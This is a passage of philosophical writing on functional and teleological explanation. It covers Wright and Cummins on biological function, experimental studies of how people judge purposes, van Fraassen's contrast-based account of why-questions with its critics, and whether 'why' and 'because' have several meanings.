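His model is an assembly line, where a worker can do many things but his function is whatever task helps explain how the line turns out its product. In general, a part's function, relative to a good explanation of what the whole system can do, is whatever the part can do that the explanation relies on. The heart's function is to pump because a good explanation of how the body carries food, oxygen and waste around relies on the heart's ability to pump. This account leaves out how the animal came to have a heart.

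The sound of the heart is a harder case for Cummins's account of function than for Wright's. Every part of the circulatory system adds to its overall noise, and the heart explains why that noise throbs. Since this correctly explains something the system can do, Cummins's account seems to make throbbing a function of the heart. Cummins replies that talk of functions makes more sense the more the organisation of the parts explains. Analysing a system is worthwhile when its parts do simpler things than the whole, and things of a different type, so analysing a noise into smaller noises achieves very little. He admits that this makes having a function a matter of degree, and that philosophers may find this disappointing.

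The definition also has trouble with failure. It requires a part to be capable of performing its function, so a heart too deformed to pump would not have the function of pumping. Cummins notices a similar problem when people say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't, and he sets such remarks aside as being about the designer's intentions. But a doctor who says that a deformed heart is failing to do its job is not talking about a designer. A historical account can make sense of the doctor's remark if it applies to hearts in general, because there are so many hearts now as a result of earlier hearts pumping.

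### Whether selection explains why a part is there

Cummins also denied that natural selection allows a part's function to explain its presence. Many freshwater protozoans, which are single-celled organisms, have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is too little water. He thought the sac's presence almost certainly had the same explanation in both groups. If so, the explanation cannot be that the sac expels excess water.

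More generally, he argues that an organism has whatever parts its genes specify. Mutations change the genes regardless of whether the change will be useful. Natural selection can then "trim the set" of genetic plans by removing some of them, but it cannot alter a plan.

This is right about a single mutation in a single animal. But "Why do animals have hearts?" is usually a question about populations, and Cummins accepts that selection can help to explain why a certain kind of organism still exists. Hearts also evolved in many steps. Each later mutation happened in an animal that was alive because earlier, cruder hearts had pumped well enough, so past pumping affected which mutations could build on one another. The marine protozoans may show only that a part can remain after it stops serving its first use. If their ancestors lived in fresh water, they could have the sac because it once expelled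 water, even though doing so no longer helps them.

Wright and Cummins disagree about what "function" means, but a biologist can use both ideas. She can ask what hearts did in the past that led to animals having them today, and what a heart contributes to the body now. The answer to both questions is pumping, so examples like the heart do little to distinguish the two accounts.

### The stone that tells the time

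A change of use separates what a thing is for now from what it was made or selected for. Cummins imagines a block of stone that falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic of the zodiac. For centuries, local people tell the time by its shadow. He accepts that regular use can give a thing a function, so the stone's function may be to tell the time. But the stone is not there because it tells the time, since nobody put it there. An ordinary sundial is different because whoever put it up believed that its shadow would show the hour. That belief explains why the sundial is there, so the explanation would hold even if the sundial had never worked.

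On Wright's definition, telling the time is not a function of the fallen stone, at least if "is there" means "got there". It may be one if the phrase can also mean "stayed there". Suppose the villagers would have cleared the stone away long ago if it had been useless. Then it is still there because it tells the time, and both of Wright's conditions hold.

The biologists who disagreed about noses and glasses were divided in much the same way.

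### Straws that became wind chimes

In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe tested whether people without philosophical training separate a thing's purpose from what explains it. In their first experiment, 800 adults each read a story online about an object whose use had changed. In one, somebody had made metal tubes as straws, but everyone in the town later agreed that the tubes should be wind chimes instead. In others, blankets became towels, ice cube trays became organisers, and washboards became percussion instruments. Half of the participants read the reverse, such as wind chimes becoming straws.

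Some participants then read that a person in the town wanted to know why the tubes look and feel as they do, and rated the statement that the tubes are the way they are "so that they can make music when the wind blows". Others read that the person wanted to know what the tubes are for, and rated the statement that the tubes are for making music when the wind blows. Music was the original purpose in one version of the story and the new purpose in the other. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), and these are the averages over all four objects.

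| Question | Original purpose | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the object's features? | 4.92 | 3.09 |
| What is the object for? | 3.88 | 4.36 |

The town's decision did not change the object's history. Participants judging an explanation strongly favoured the original purpose, while those judging what the object is for slightly favoured the new one.

How strongly participants preferred the original purpose clearly depended on the question, and the researchers had planned in advance to test this. They had not planned to compare the two purposes within each question, and the preference for the new purpose was less than half a point. It is therefore safer to conclude that the preference for the original purpose disappeared than that it reversed.

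Joo and colleagues write that participants "clearly understood" that only the designed purpose could explain the features, which is a little strong. The average of 3.09 is not far below the midpoint of 3.5, so a fair number of people must have had some sympathy for the idea that tubes made as straws are the way they are so that they can make music. Each person also answered only one question, so the experiment shows that the two questions get different answers, but not that the same person would give both.

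### What changes a purpose

The town in the first experiment had both agreed on a new use and adopted it. In a second experiment, with 768 new participants, Joo and colleagues varied agreement and use separately. Participants rated how much they agreed that an object was for its new purpose. Ratings averaged 4.18 when everybody used it that way and 2.96 when nobody did. They averaged 3.91 when everybody agreed that the object should have the new use and 3.22 when nobody did. Use and agreement each raised the ratings, whether or not the other was present.

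A new use seems to matter more when a whole community adopts it. Earlier studies had found that one person's unusual use of an object does little to change what others think it is for. But when Deborah Siegel and Maureen Callanan told people about an object that somebody had made to trap bugs but many people now used to collect raindrops, adults and children as young as five tended to say it was for collecting raindrops.

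In a third experiment, Joo and colleagues varied how well the object did its new job. The average rating was 3.91 for objects that did it well and 2.49 for those that did it badly. Success mattered less once the town had adopted the new use, but even then, objects that did the job badly averaged only 2.92, below the midpoint. On the whole, people did not accept that a tube was for making music if it made music badly, even when everyone in the town treated it as a wind chime.

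The fourth experiment used stranger objects. In one story, a factory making charcoal crayons accidentally mixes in five chemicals. People setting off fireworks then try the crayons because they need something that turns bright yellow when it burns. The researchers varied whether the crayons did this well, and whether the five chemicals were the ones usually involved in such a colour change. Ratings were again higher when the crayons worked well (3.19) than when they didn't (1.46). Whether the chemicals were the usual ones made no statistically significant difference. Even the successful crayons scored below the midpoint, so most people probably still thought of them as crayons.

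These results complicate the earlier advice that two people who understand a "why" differently can restate it as "What is it for?", because that question may be ambiguous too. A reviewer of the paper suggested that "is for" might express two concepts, one tied to what the maker intended and one to what people do now. In some conditions the ratings clustered in two groups, as they would if people understood the question in two ways. But they would also cluster if everyone understood it the same way and treated it as a yes-or-no matter, and Joo and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. A speaker can avoid the ambiguity by asking what a thing was made for, or what people use it for.

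A natural thing can also have a purpose that doesn't explain why it exists. "That mountain is for grazing goats" may just mean that local farmers graze goats there, but "That mountain exists so that goats can graze on it" is a false claim about how the mountain came to be there.

### When people let a function explain

The wind-chime experiment compared a maker's purpose with one that came too late to matter. Lombrozo and Carey had earlier studied intermediate cases. They gave 36 Harvard students stories in which the same useful feature came about in different ways. In one set, Sally owns a park with caves that tourists like for their echoes, and the caves end up large.

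- In the first version, Sally enlarges the caves to improve the echo.
- In the second, she enlarges them because she has noticed that tourists prefer large caves, without realising that the echo is the reason.
- In the third, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer.

The students judged whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was an acceptable answer to why Sally's caves are large. Across all the stories, 86% accepted this kind of answer when the maker intended the effect, 50% when the effect influenced a maker who did not know about it, and 17% when the change was an accident. The large caves echo and please the tourists in every version, so the students were responding to the history. The results did not differ measurably between stories about a cave, a cat's ears and a satellite dish.

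Wright's definition fits the first and third versions well, but it does not predict the even split over the second. In the second version, the echo helped cause the enlargement, because without it the tourists would not have preferred large caves. Some students may have missed this, but in a follow-up with two similar stories, 81% of answers correctly agreed that the maker would probably not have made the change without the useful effect, and only 53% accepted the effect as an explanation.

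Lombrozo and Carey concluded that people also want the process to fit a general pattern. In one of their stories, Fred breeds gophers to eat weeds and gives them all pointy claws because that kind sells best. He doesn't know that customers like the claws because they damage weed roots. Among participants who read a single story of this type, 58% accepted the useful effect as an explanation, compared with 81% of those who had first read two other stories in which Fred did the same sort of thing. Repeating stories about accidents produced no such increase.

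Natural selection is a familiar pattern with no intention behind it. In another experiment, people accepted a feature's usefulness as an explanation at least as often when it had evolved as when it was designed. Of those who read how lemurs or other animals had evolved the feature, 94% accepted the explanation, compared with 78% of those who read that scientists had bred the animals for it. Each group had only about 18 people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

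Lombrozo and Carey suggest that people want explanations to help them with future cases. This is why someone explaining a forest fire mentions the campfire and leaves out the oxygen. It might also be why Boorse's leak is so unconvincing, since leaks do not usually persist by gassing the people who come to repair them. Lombrozo and Carey did not test a case like that.

This means that Cummins's account does not describe how people ordinarily use such explanations. It does not refute him, because he was arguing about what functions really explain in science, and most people could be wrong to think that the usefulness of large eyes explains why lemurs have them.

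### Judging by fit

The students in these experiments could read the history of each feature, but outside a laboratory people usually have to guess it. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, propose that people do this partly by judging how well a thing's form suits its supposed purpose. The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, uses its very long, thin middle finger to pull grubs out of logs. The finger suits this task so well that it is natural to conclude it evolved for it.

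They tested the idea on 852 adults in five experiments, most of which involved invented animals. "Yugrens", for example, have large paws, which are better suited to balancing on rocky ground than to detecting predators. Participants chose between pairs of explanations and rated how well each feature fitted its function, along with five other things, such as how important the function was for survival. Fit predicted their choices better than any other rating, though it accounted for only 23% of the variation.

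Knowing a feature's function also seems to make people less demanding about its causes. When an explanation didn't include a function, participants found it more satisfying if it had more detail about how natural selection had produced the feature. The extra detail mattered less when the explanation included a function.

Good fit can mislead people about what a thing was made or selected for. Noses suit glasses very well, but only because people made glasses to suit noses. In the last experiment, 171 adults judged statements that cite a purpose where scientists recognise none, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", and accepted 52% of them. Each extra point of fit on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 under time pressure and by about 2 without it. Fit therefore still influenced people's judgements when they had time to think.

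This result is compatible with those of Lombrozo and Carey. People think that a purpose explains a feature only if it helped to produce the feature, and when they don't know the history, a good fit is evidence that it did. The results for the straws and wind chimes are also compatible with this. The researchers deliberately chose objects that could easily have been made for either purpose, so fit could not show which one they were made for, and participants who were asked for an explanation relied on the history they had read.

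Fit strongly affected whether people accepted an explanation, but in the crayon experiment it had no clear effect on what they thought the crayons were for. Success had a large effect there. Success is not enough for people to accept an explanation, however. Sally's accidentally enlarged caves echo well, but few students accepted the echo as the reason for their size. Joo and colleagues take the contrast as further evidence that having a purpose differs from being explained by it.

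That may be right, but the experiments measured fit in different ways. Liquin and Lombrozo asked people how well familiar features, such as paws and teeth, suited familiar tasks. Participants who read the crayon story were told that certain unnamed chemicals happened to suit a process they had never heard of. People may care less about a fit they cannot see for themselves. None of these experiments asked both questions about the same objects while varying both their fit and their history, which would be a fairer comparison.

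All the objects whose use changed were artifacts, so the intentions of a maker or a community might have settled what they were for. Joo and colleagues suggest asking people about herons, whose wings evolved for flight but also help them fish. If people say that the wings are for fishing but deny that herons have wings so that they can fish, they can separate a thing's purpose from its explanation even when nobody decided what it was for.

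## How contrast and relevance fix what a why-question asks

In the experiment about tubes that became wind chimes, participants read what a character in the story wanted to know. Outside an experiment, the asker usually just says "why" and the listener has to work out the rest. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued that a why-question consists of its words and two things the conversation supplies: the alternatives the asker has in mind, and the kind of link between reason and fact that interests the asker.

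### Moving the stress

Van Fraassen begins with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A speaker can stress any of three words in it.

- With the stress on "Adam", the speaker wants to know why it was Adam who ate the apple and not, say, Eve.
- With the stress on "apple", the speaker wants to know why Adam ate that and not some other fruit in the garden.
- With the stress on "eat", the speaker wants to know why Adam didn't, for instance, hand the apple back to Eve untouched.

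"Because he was hungry" is a good answer to "Why did he eat the apple?" when the stress is on "eat", but a bad one when the stress is on "apple", since a pear would have filled him just as well. The contrast class changes with the stress, but the fact being explained stays the same. Philosophers call the particular alternative the asker has in mind the foil.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used a version of a well-known story in which a priest asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton says it's because that's where the money is. The two have different foils in mind. As Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* explains, the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, for example, corner shops. The story is almost certainly untrue, and Cocheo's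 *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* calls the line "the quote that never was".

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing Things for Reasons* points out that the joke can work either because Sutton is dodging the question or because his explanation is so obvious that the question looks stupid. Garfinkel's diagnosis allows for both, because the reply doesn't explain the priest's contrast but fully explains Sutton's. Both men are talking about Sutton's reasons, so they agree about the kind of answer and differ only about which alternatives the question concerns.

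A contrast can determine whether a question has an answer. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and few of them do. Van Fraassen imagines a mother asking why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when his brothers don't. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose somebody asks why the mayor has paresis just after learning that everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis. That question has no answer, because nobody knows why he developed the disease when the other members didn't.

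### A question with three parts

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

- **P** is the topic, his name for the explanandum.
- **X** is the contrast class, a set containing the topic and its alternatives.
- **R** is the relevance relation, the link that a reason must have to the topic and its contrast class.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true. To answer the question, A must also stand in relation R to P and X. In his view, "because" indicates only that A is relevant in this way and makes no claim about causes or laws.

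A question of this kind assumes that its topic is true, that nothing else in its contrast class is, and that some true statement bears the relation R to the topic and contrast class. If one of these assumptions is false, the right response is to reject the question, as people do when they reply that Adam never ate a pear. They may also reject a question because under their theory there is nothing to explain. Followers of Aristotle asked Galileo's followers why a moving body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, but later physicists stopped thinking this needed a reason.

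A relevant answer can still be a poor one. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. To measure how strongly an answer favours the topic, we must set aside our knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise its probability is already 1. The best answer, combined with the remaining background knowledge, implies the topic and rules out every alternative. A weaker answer shifts the probabilities in the topic's favour.

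Such an answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In his example there are a thousand alternatives. Before the answer, the topic and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the remaining 990 share a probability of 0.01. Afterwards, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others about 0.001. The answer favours the topic because the topic was only as likely as the nine others before, and is now about a hundred times as likely as any of them.

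One answer can also make another irrelevant. Each department at a university admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into, so the university admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Suppose Janet applied to study history and was turned down. "She applied to study history" is a better answer than "she is a woman", because once we know which department she applied to, her sex makes no further difference to her chances.

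This comparison applies only to answers of the kind the asker wants. If someone asks what physically killed Peter, "a heavy blow on the head" doesn't become a worse answer just because everybody already knows that Paul murdered him. Van Fraassen was less confident about how to grade answers than about the triple, and he offered no formula for combining his standards.

### The same contrast with different answers

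To illustrate the relevance relation, van Fraassen asks why the blood circulates through the body. One answer is that the heart pumps it through the arteries, and another is that it circulates to bring oxygen to all the tissues. He does not state a contrast class, but "rather than standing still" suits both answers, because blood would stand still if the heart did not pump it, and still blood would not keep the tissues supplied with oxygen. The same topic and contrast can therefore take an answer about process or one about purpose.

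If contrast settles everything, the two askers must have different foils in mind. Perhaps one is comparing moving blood with still blood, and the other is comparing animals that have a circulation with animals that don't. That will sometimes be true, but it is harder to believe of another of his examples, in which a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, because the father presumably wanted an answer like "because we are expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and the father is afraid that he has caused a short circuit, the son's reply tells him what he needs to know. In both situations the father is asking why the light is on rather than off, so a difference in foils doesn't explain why he wants different answers.

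Current flowing through the switch and current bypassing it are two processes, so the worried father would already have to be interested in the process for this to be his real contrast.

Van Fraassen also imagines being asked why he got up at seven that morning. If the person wants to know what led up to it, he would say the milkman's clatter woke him. If the person wants a motive, he would say there was no real reason, since he had nothing he particularly wanted to do and could easily have stayed in bed. The foil in both cases is staying in bed, but only the first question has an answer.

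He traces this idea to Aristotle, and the porch light is his modern version of Aristotle's lantern. He thinks four causes are probably too few to cover all the interests people have, and an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson supports this view. After a fatal road accident, a physician attributes the death to a haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to the brakes, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the corner. None of these answers gives a purpose, so sorting answers by relevance allows finer distinctions than sorting them by the three readings of "why".

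All of this variation comes from the context of the question, so it leaves open whether "why" also has several dictionary meanings.

### A difference between fact and foil

A contrast restricts which answers will work, although it does not settle the reading. According to Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a causal explanation of why one thing happened rather than another has to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

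A drought can explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, if those years had no drought. It can't explain why there is a famine in India rather than in another country with the same drought. The Indian government's failure to store enough food may explain that, if the other country stored enough.

Lipton prefers his own condition to David Lewis's, which requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened instead. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University in Australia rather than to Oxford, and he explained that Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would fail Lipton's, because Oxford's invitation would be its counterpart.

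The condition is plausible for cases like these, but the idea of a counterpart needs more work, as Lipton acknowledges. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, although there is no second thermometer to compare it with. Fact and foil may also differ in many ways, and only some of the differences explain anything. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* gives the example of milk that has gone off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have kept if the Queen had put it back, yet people accept Clover's failure as an explanation and not the Queen's. The contrast between sour and fresh milk does not account for this, since both failures made a difference to whether the milk went off.

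A foil is still useful to the person asking. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner has a complete list of the causes. Many of them are also needed for the car to run at all, so removing one might only stop the engine. It helps far more to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally, because that contrast sets aside everything the two conditions share.

### Does the contrast steer the reading?

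Lipton's condition suggests that a contrast will also narrow the reading when both outcomes would have served a purpose equally well, because that purpose then cannot explain why one happened rather than the other. This is why the cold air, and not the threat of starvation, explained the date Mayr's warbler left.

A contrast between designs can suggest that the asker wants a purpose, and a contrast between moments that they want a process, though this may not hold in general. For example, someone who asks why hearts have valves rather than none probably wants to hear that valves stop blood from flowing backwards. If they ask a friend why her heart is beating faster now than it was ten minutes ago, they probably want to hear that she has just run upstairs.

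But the friend's heart is a counterexample. Her muscles need more oxygen now than they did ten minutes ago, so "to get more oxygen to her muscles" answers the question too. It is also easy to find a contrast between moments that mainly calls for a purpose. If the porch light is on tonight but was off last night, the natural explanation is that the family is expecting company.

The question of why trees have leaves in May rather than in January can be about process or purpose. Warmer, longer days bring the buds into leaf in spring, and a leaf in January would catch little light and might freeze. The question of why the warbler leaves in late August rather than in December also allows both readings, because a bird that waited until December would starve.

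The other half of the rule also has exceptions. The mutant thale cress has leaves that are wavy rather than flat, but the waviness serves no purpose. A giraffe has seven neck bones rather than a dozen because it inherited that number, as nearly all mammals do. A kettle may have no handle because the handle fell off.

The rule about designs and moments is therefore only a rough guide. It works when someone chose the design or selection favoured it, and when the moments differ in what set the event off but not in what the event was good for. Lipton's condition accounts for the exceptions better, but it applies to causes, so a purpose can meet it only through somebody's wish or a history of selection. The condition also leaves some questions undecided, since the contrast "rather than standing still" rules out neither the heart's pumping nor the need for oxygen as an answer.

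Van Fraassen thought that contrast could not be entirely separated from the kind of reason a person wants. In a single conversation, someone might want to know what circumstances led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear, such as Eve's offering him an apple, and what motives led him to eat it rather than refuse it. These examples all name the alternative, or foil. It takes experiments to find out which foil listeners supply when nobody names one.

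### Can any truth explain any other?

If contrast alone does not fix what a why-question asks, much depends on the relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon (1987) objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that van Fraassen had put no limits on this relation. If any relation can count as the relevance relation, then for any two truths there is a context in which one explains the other.

Kitcher and Salmon gave the example of asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day of that year, with astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then be a relevant answer, and astrological theory might predict the death from it. They thought the question should be rejected because, according to modern science, there is no such influence.

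An answer can favour its topic without explaining it. Given the angle of the sun, the length of a flagpole's shadow fixes the pole's height, just as the height fixes the shadow's length. The shadow's length therefore favours the pole's actual height over every other height, but it does not normally explain it. Van Fraassen knew this and relied on relevance to tell the two cases apart.

He also thought that a change of context could reverse such an explanation, and wrote a short story to show it. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower casts its shadow over the terrace. The owner explains the shadow by the tower's height, and says he built it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A maid tells the guest instead that the owner had killed a woman he loved, and that he built the tower high enough to keep a vow that at every sunset its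 shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love.

If the maid is right, the shadow's length helps explain the tower's height, but only because the owner wanted a shadow of that length before he built the tower. Van Fraassen describes this as a change from one sort of efficient cause to another, namely a person's desires. The story therefore shows how a purpose can reverse an explanation, but it doesn't support the idea that an unplanned shadow could explain a tower's height, let alone that the planets could explain a death.

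Defenders of van Fraassen reply that he did limit relevance. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, follow Alan Richardson in quoting van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context then selects from the scientifically relevant factors. On this view he would reject the question about Kennedy for the same reason as his critics.

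Van Fraassen's text is less clear than this reply suggests. In discussing why an electrical conductor has warped, he writes that a request for the events leading up to the warping would allow "even spells cast by witches" as relevant, because answers are evaluated later. One can reconcile the two passages by saying that a spell is the right type of event but that science gives no reason to believe it warped anything. Still, his formal definition of a why-question doesn't include the limit, and that omission was part of the complaint.

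The proposed limit also depends on what scientists accept at the time. In Lloyd and Anderson's example, Bill asks why one person in a group developed lung cancer and the others did not, and he wants an answer about smoking. Jane replies that the person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick cannot dismiss the question because his tarot reader told him smoking is irrelevant, but he could dismiss it if he justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant. Likewise, people with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should say that they don't know, rather than reject the question about Kennedy.

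Salmon wanted a stronger distinction, between explanations that are correct and those that people merely find acceptable. Lloyd and Anderson answer that current science is the only way to find out what is really relevant, so the stronger distinction would make no difference to how people ask, answer and judge why-questions. This is a good reply if the aim is to describe what people do, but smoking caused lung cancer before any scientist thought it did, and a doctor who blamed something else at the time was wrong, however reasonable he was.

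Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If he puts no limits on relevance, anything can explain anything. If he does, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which he wanted to deny. That dispute is about what makes scientific theories good, and it matters less for the ambiguity of "why", since both sides accept that pumping and carrying oxygen are relevant to the circulation of the blood and that context can pick between them.

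### Limits in the word "because"

People can reject some explanations without appealing to modern science. In *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, Nickel (2010) argues that the meaning of "because" rules out some explanations in every context. People accept that the moon is where it is because of where it was earlier, but not that it is there because of where it will be later, even if the prediction is correct. Nickel points out that they would deny the second statement, which suggests that it is false and not merely unhelpful.

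Díez, Khalifa and Leuridan reply in *General Theories of Explanation* that the same test would count against the statement about the past. Someone comparing Kepler's description of orbits with Newton's account of the forces behind them could also deny that the moon's earlier position explains its present one. They add that one can explain the pressure of a gas in a container by its volume and temperature, or its temperature by its pressure and volume.

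The gas example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direction of the explanation depends on what happened to the gas and not just on the asker's interest. If somebody heats a sealed can, the rise in temperature explains the rise in pressure. If somebody quickly squeezes the gas in a bicycle pump, the squeezing explains why the gas gets hotter.

Díez and colleagues have a better case when they doubt that a single limit applies to science, mathematics and ethics alike, because causes play no part in most mathematical explanations. But one of their examples shows that the limits can be firm within one subject. John Hinckley shot Ronald Reagan, and Reagan died more than twenty years later, but it is false that Reagan died because Hinckley shot him. It is hard to imagine an interest that would make that statement true.

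### Starting from the conversation

Hunt (2022) observes in *Expressivism about explanatory relevance* that philosophers still disagree about what makes a fact relevant to an explanation. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) keep van Fraassen's emphasis on context but limit it by assuming that people use "why" and "because" to communicate about what depends on what, usually causally. They argue that many features of good explanations then follow from how people talk to one another and don't need to be added as separate rules.

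The main example is Alice, who comes back from a work trip tanned. Her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. This is a good answer because Bob can work out that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. It would be a worse answer if he knew that it had rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew where she had been.

Harding and colleagues represent the situation with a causal model, a set of variables and rules for how each depends on the others. Let A be 1 if Alice was in Rome, B be 1 if it was sunny there, and C be 1 if she went to a tanning salon, with each being 0 otherwise. The rule for her tan, E, is

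E = max(C, min(A, B)).

In the model, Alice is tanned if she was in Rome and it was sunny, or if she went to the salon, or both. If all three are true, she would have been tanned even without the salon. The salon still counts as a cause because it would have made the difference if she had not gone to Rome. The model therefore treats Rome, the sun and the salon equally as causes, and which of them Alice should mention depends on the conversation.

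Peter Gärdenfors had also started from what the listener knows, and held that an explanation makes a fact less surprising. Harding and colleagues object that a listener might be less surprised that a man isn't pregnant after hearing that he takes birth control pills, but the pills don't explain it because they play no causal role. For the same reason, the planets could not explain Kennedy's death in any context under their account. They agree with Kitcher and Salmon that van Fraassen left relevance unanalysed, and they don't share his view that explaining is no different in kind from describing.

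The same reasoning applies to the porch light. On an ordinary evening, the father knows that lights come on when somebody closes a switch, so an answer about the switch tells him nothing new, but he doesn't know that visitors are coming. When he is rewiring the house, he doesn't know which way the current is flowing. In each case, the listener can give the father the cause he is missing by considering what he already knows.

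What a person doesn't know is not always enough to determine what their why-question asks. Someone who wants to know van Fraassen's motive for getting up at seven may not have heard about the milkman, but learning about him would not answer the question. Harding and colleagues allow for this by including the listener's later interests as well as his background knowledge. They also aim to account for how norms influence which causes people name. A norm may be why people blame Clover for the milk and not the Queen.

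Purposes fit this account when they helped to bring something about. If Alice had gone to a tanning salon because she wanted to look good at a wedding, both the visit and the wish would be causes of her tan, and Bob could ask about either. Similarly, carrying oxygen is among the causes of blood circulation, provided that it helped animals with a circulation to survive and breed. A student who knows nothing about blood would learn something from being told either what its circulation is for or how the heart pumps it, so her teacher cannot tell from her ignorance alone which answer she wants. A doctor whose patient has poor circulation already knows what blood is for, and needs to find out whether the heart is pumping properly.

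## Whether "why" has several meanings or one

In van Fraassen's example, a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son tells him about the switch, but the father wants to hear about visitors. If the son is trying to help, there are three ways to describe his mistake.

1. "Why" has several dictionary meanings, including "from what cause?" and "for what purpose?", and the son picked the wrong one.
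2. "Why" has one general meaning, which context narrows. This is close to van Fraassen's view, in which context supplies the relevance relation. The son understood the word but misjudged the situation.
3. "Why" has one meaning, a request for reasons, and purposes are one kind of reason. The son gave a true answer that was of no use to his father.

If "why" has several meanings, they could be related, like those of "healthy". A healthy boy is well, and healthy meals keep him well. Linguists call this polysemy, which Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, defines as a word's having more than one sense. "Bank", by contrast, is two unrelated words that happen to share a spelling. Philosophers usually want evidence before they accept an extra sense, because speakers would have to learn each one. Paul Grice's rule, which Shaheen (2014) quotes in *Meaning and Explanation*, was "do not multiply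 senses beyond necessity".

### Joining two readings in one sentence

Linguists can test whether a word has two senses by writing two sentences, each using the word in one of the suspected senses, then merging them so that the word appears only once. One occurrence of a word can normally carry only one sense, so if the word does have two, the merged sentence should lose one of the readings or sound like a pun.

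Shaheen illustrates this with "light". "The sky is light and the dumbbell is light" can mean that the sky is pale and the dumbbell weighs little, but "The sky and the dumbbell are light" can mean that only as a joke. "Teacher" has one meaning that leaves the person's sex open, so "Anna and Tom are teachers" doesn't sound like a pun.

One sentence can combine Van Fraassen's two answers about the blood: "The blood circulates because the heart pumps it and to carry oxygen to the tissues." The sentence is clumsy but not a pun. It is a poor test of whether "because" has several meanings, since "because" introduces only the first answer and "to" introduces the second. Some of the clumsiness probably comes from joining a clause to an infinitive.

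It is hard to combine a process and a purpose under one "because", since nobody says "because to carry oxygen". Someone asked why blood circulates could say "because the heart pumps it and the tissues need oxygen", which sounds ordinary. But the tissues need oxygen before the blood arrives, so this answer may just join two causes.

A sentence with a single "why" avoids the problem. Suppose a doctor says that blood circulates because the heart pumps it, and that the heart has valves to stop blood flowing backwards. Her patient later reports, "She explained why blood circulates and the heart has valves." The report is true and sounds normal even though the first explanation was about a process and the second about a purpose, so "why" behaves here like "teacher" rather than "light".

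This is only weak evidence for a single meaning. Shaheen thinks "book" has one sense for the physical object and another for the text, but "This book is popular but musty" sounds fine, even though "popular" describes the text and "musty" describes the paper. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* discusses such sentences and says that ambiguity tests may be "significantly harder to execute than previously thought".

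Even a reliable test would only show how many meanings a word has, not how many kinds of thing it applies to. As Shaheen points out, "jade" has one meaning, although there are two quite different types of jade. Similarly, in *Is 'cause' ambiguous?*, Corkum (2022) argues, partly on the basis of the joining test, that "cause" is not ambiguous, and then looks for other ways to describe the language of people who believe in several kinds of causation.

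### Two senses of "because"

Shaheen applied the test to "because" and concluded that it has two senses, one for causes and one for grounds, rather than separate senses for cause and purpose. Philosophers use "ground" to mean what a fact consists in or holds in virtue of.

One of Shaheen's examples is a football match that Germany won against Portugal. One person says that Germany won because Portugal's Pepe got a red card, which is a cause. Another says that Germany won because they scored four more goals, which is what winning consisted in. A bystander can settle the disagreement by saying that Germany won because they scored four more goals and because Pepe got a red card. Shaheen thinks this sentence sounds bad without the second "because". He gets the same result for "why".

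This judgement is open to doubt. "Germany won because they scored four more goals and Pepe got a red card" sounds at most slightly odd, and some of that oddness may come from hearing the red card as a separate piece of news.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has a different objection. The motion of the molecules in a gas causes their motion a moment later, and that later motion grounds the gas's temperature at that moment. It seems right to say that the gas has that temperature because of how its molecules were moving earlier. This "because" covers both a causal step and a grounding step, so Schaffer concludes that the word has a single general meaning.

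Shaheen replies that the second sense may be loose enough to include causal steps, as long as some other step isn't causal. He draws a comparison with "extract". A company literally extracts gold from the earth and metaphorically extracts value from the gold. One can also say that it extracts value from the earth, without giving "extract" a third sense.

But this reply undermines the football example. If the red card helped Germany score more goals, and winning consists in scoring more goals, then the loose sense should cover the red card too, and the sentence with one "because" should sound fine. Shaheen's other reply avoids this difficulty by treating the gas example as an ordinary causal explanation, like saying that a general died because she had a heart attack.

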